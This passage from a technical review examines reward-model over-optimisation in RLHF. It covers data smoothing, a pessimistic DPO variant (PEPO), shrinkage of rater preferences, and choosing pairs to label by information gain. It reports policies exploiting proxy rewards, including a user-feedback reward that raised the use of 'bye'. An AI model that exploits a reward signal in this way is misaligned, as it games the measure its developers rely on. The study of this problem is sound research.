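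In a simulation with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 responses, iterative data smoothing reached the best reward, while maximum likelihood and its pessimistic version both over-optimised. Zhu and colleagues suggest that pessimism failed because their simulation left out the limit on reward size that the proof requires. A finite penalty cannot offset a score that grows without limit, so the rewards need to be bounded or shrunk before pessimism can work. The simulation used only one random seed, and Zhu and colleagues note that the outcome depends heavily on which comparisons are sampled.

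The experiments also included language models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. With maximum likelihood, the loss on held-out pairs started to rise after one or two passes, and the gold reward fell within a few thousand steps of PPO. With smoothing, the loss kept falling and the gold reward kept rising. These runs used a β of 0.7, so each original label kept only 9% of its weight after two passes, and the reward model was learning largely from its own predictions on both common and rare kinds of text. The results support smoothing in general, but don't show that it helped most where comparisons were rare.

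### A pessimistic version of DPO

Barla and colleagues apply pessimism to DPO with a method called PEPO. They divide the preference pairs into equal parts and train a separate policy on each. The combined policy then gives each response a probability roughly proportional to the lowest probability any of the separate policies gives it. If three policies give a response probabilities of 30%, 25% and 2%, its combined probability is based on the 2%.

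In their theory, each policy also treats its own data cautiously, counting k wins in n comparisons as k wins in n + 2. This adds two imaginary losses, whereas a Beta(1,1) prior adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss.

| Observed wins | Plain share | Beta(1,1) shrinkage | Two imaginary losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 70% | 69% |
| 0 of 2 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

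Both corrections reduce trust in two wins, but only shrinkage raises the estimate for a response that lost twice. Barla and colleagues treated the size of this correction as a setting and found that it made little difference, so the caution comes mainly from the disagreement between policies.

When policies are combined by taking the lowest probability any of them gives a response, a single label should be able to suppress a rare behaviour but hardly promote it. Suppose only one pair in the dataset contains the behaviour, so only one of three policies trains on it. If the rater preferred the response with the behaviour, that policy makes it more likely, but the other two stay near the starting model, so the lowest probability barely changes. If the rater preferred the other response, that policy makes the behaviour less likely and the lowest probability falls. This is useful when the rater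 noticed a real harm, but unfair when the rater simply disliked a good answer.

Barla and colleagues trained policies on UltraFeedback and compared them with their starting models on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes over the data and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At its best, PEPO won 76% of comparisons with a Llama model and 87% with a Mistral model. The better of two other pessimistic variants of DPO won 71% and 83%. Selecting the DPO checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs didn't solve the problem, because DPO gave better responses at a different stage of training.

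The proof covers only a finite list of prompts and responses, and the bound grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses. For 1,000 prompts with ten possible responses each, that factor is 100,000. The theorem would also require 51 policies to hold with 95% confidence. Dividing HelpSteer3's roughly 90 Bash pairs among them would leave each policy with one or two. The experiments used only two or three policies, and with the two 7-billion-parameter models, adding more policies made the results worse because each policy had less training data. Such splitting probably harms behaviours with few pairs first.

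### A missing experiment

These language-model results are all averages over many kinds of request. No published experiment appears to break over-optimisation down by how many labels each behaviour had, so the claim that policies exploit reward models where labels are few rests mainly on theory and simulation.

*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) argues that reward models develop separate internal mechanisms, or circuits, for different kinds of preference. On this account, the circuits for rare situations get little training, so their predictions are overconfident and a policy can exploit them. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as motivation for a proposed method and doesn't test whether exploitation increases when there are fewer labels.

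*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) does track a single behaviour, saying "bye". Its reward included a prediction of whether users would react to a message with a heart. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% before training to 2.0% with a moderate weight on that prediction and 2.8% with a high weight. With the high weight, some responses used the word repeatedly. Friendly farewells had often received hearts, so the cause may have been a misleading pattern in plentiful data rather than a lack of labels.

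A controlled test would randomly assign how many labels each style of answer gets. A researcher could choose several styles, such as tables or worked examples, and use a gold model to label thousands of pairs that contain them. They would keep 1,000 pairs for some styles, 100 for others and ten for the rest, then train a reward model on those pairs and a policy against that model. They would repeat this with the styles reassigned, and compare the proxy and gold rewards for each style at equal KL divergence. If having few labels causes over-optimisation, the proxy should overrate a style most in the runs where it had ten pairs. The test should vary styles as well as topics, because only answers to the same prompt compete with each other.

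### Which raters lose from shrinkage

Among raters too, shrinkage has the most effect on those with the fewest ratings. Raj compared PEBS with a single line shared by all participants, for each of 1,394 people in PRISM. PEBS predicted held-out ratings better for 1,002 (71.9%) and worse for 392 (28.1%). The effects varied most among participants with few ratings. Raj presents the 28.1% as a drawback of shrinkage, which can be wrong about the rare rater who really is extreme. He recommends a separate check on minority raters when they matter to a decision.

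But the raters whom PEBS hurt in this comparison are probably not the extreme ones. A shared line makes no correction for individuals, so even a partial correction helps a rater with an extreme scale. A rater close to the average has little to gain, and a noisy correction can make their predictions worse. Correcting the offset increases a rater's expected error when their true offset is less than √(wV/(2 − w)) from the average, where w is the shrinkage weight and V is the sampling variance. With Raj's variances, this distance is about 3 points for a rater with 46 ratings and 6 points for one with five. If offsets are normally distributed, 23% of raters are within the first distance and 43% are within the second. The 28.1% whom PEBS hurt could therefore be mostly typical raters.

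Extreme raters do worse with PEBS than with a separate line for each person. Under the general formula for shrinkage, shrinking the offset increases the expected error for people more than √(2T + V) from the average. That distance is 16 points for people who gave 46 ratings, which about 15% of raters would exceed, and 18 points for people who gave five, which about 9% would exceed. PEBS did better than separate lines for 77.3% of participants, and the other 22.7% did as well or better with their own line.

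An audit of minority raters should therefore compare PEBS with both a shared line and separate lines. It could use half of each person's ratings to measure how far they are from the average, and the other half to make these comparisons. Raj found that demographic characteristics explain almost none of the differences on PRISM, so an audit by age or education alone would probably miss most of the people affected.

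Rating scales are also a fairly mild case, because correcting them doesn't change which response the reward model ranks first for a given person. Shrinking a group's preferences toward the overall average can change that ranking. Suppose nine of ten votes from a small group favour the brief answer, while 30% of all votes do. With a prior worth 20 votes, the group's estimate is (9 + 6)/(10 + 20), or 50%, so a strong preference becomes a tie. An uncertainty penalty wouldn't restore the preference, and it will push the scores of the group's favourite answers down further if those answers appear in few comparisons.

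This can become permanent if the developer collects new votes on the policy's responses. Once the policy stops writing brief answers, the group can't vote for them, so the estimate never improves.

### Choosing what to label next

Targeted labelling addresses the lack of votes directly. In the first example, giving each of the ten rare behaviours 99 more labels would make their scores as reliable as the rest. This would take 990 labels, adding 1% to the 99,010 already collected. In the harm example, if the flagged behaviour received ten more votes and nine were "harmful", its estimated harm rate would rise from 18% to 51%, even with the unsuitable prior.

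Developers first have to decide which pairs to label. Zhu and colleagues suggest labelling the pair whose difference in features is covered worst by the existing comparisons. In the Bayesian linear head example, 20 more Bash pairs would cut the uncertainty about correct syntax from 0.44 to 0.33. Another 20 pairs about directness would cut that uncertainty by only 1%.

A related rule chooses the pair with the highest expected information gain. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, calculate this from many plausible versions of a reward model as

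information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a vote is, and equals 1 bit for an even split. If two versions of the model both predict 50%, the gain is 0 bits. If one predicts 10% and the other 90%, their average is still 50%, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The rule therefore collects votes where the model lacks knowledge rather than where people disagree, provided that the differences between versions accurately reflect what the model doesn't know.

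Zhou and Biyik produce these versions with little computation by tracking uncertainty in a small set of directions among the network's weights and updating it after every vote. In simulated control tasks, their method needed no more votes than ensembles, dropout and other Bayesian methods to reach a given accuracy, and it ran much faster. These results may not carry over to language models. The control tasks are far simpler than judging text, and in Gleave and Irving's early language-model test, choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement was no better than choosing them at random.

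Information gain also measures everything the reward model could learn, whether or not it would affect the policy. A developer concerned about over-optimisation could instead train a trial policy, look for kinds of response that have become much more common, and send examples to raters. This check would have caught the rise in farewells, but it finds only overrated behaviours. Underrated ones disappear from the policy's responses, so to find them the developer would also have to send raters some responses that the policy now avoids.

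Choosing better pairs helps rarely heard raters only if people from their group judge those pairs. Zhou and Biyik's method, like most methods of this kind, assumes a single set of preferences behind all the votes. If a group supplies 5% of the votes, a thousand extra votes from the usual pool will include only about 50 from that group, and will mostly reduce the reward model's uncertainty about what everyone else prefers. A developer could use the same calculation to choose raters too, by estimating each group's preferences separately and asking the group whose answer is least certain. That requires knowing which raters belong to the same group, which is hard to establish when each has cast only a few votes.
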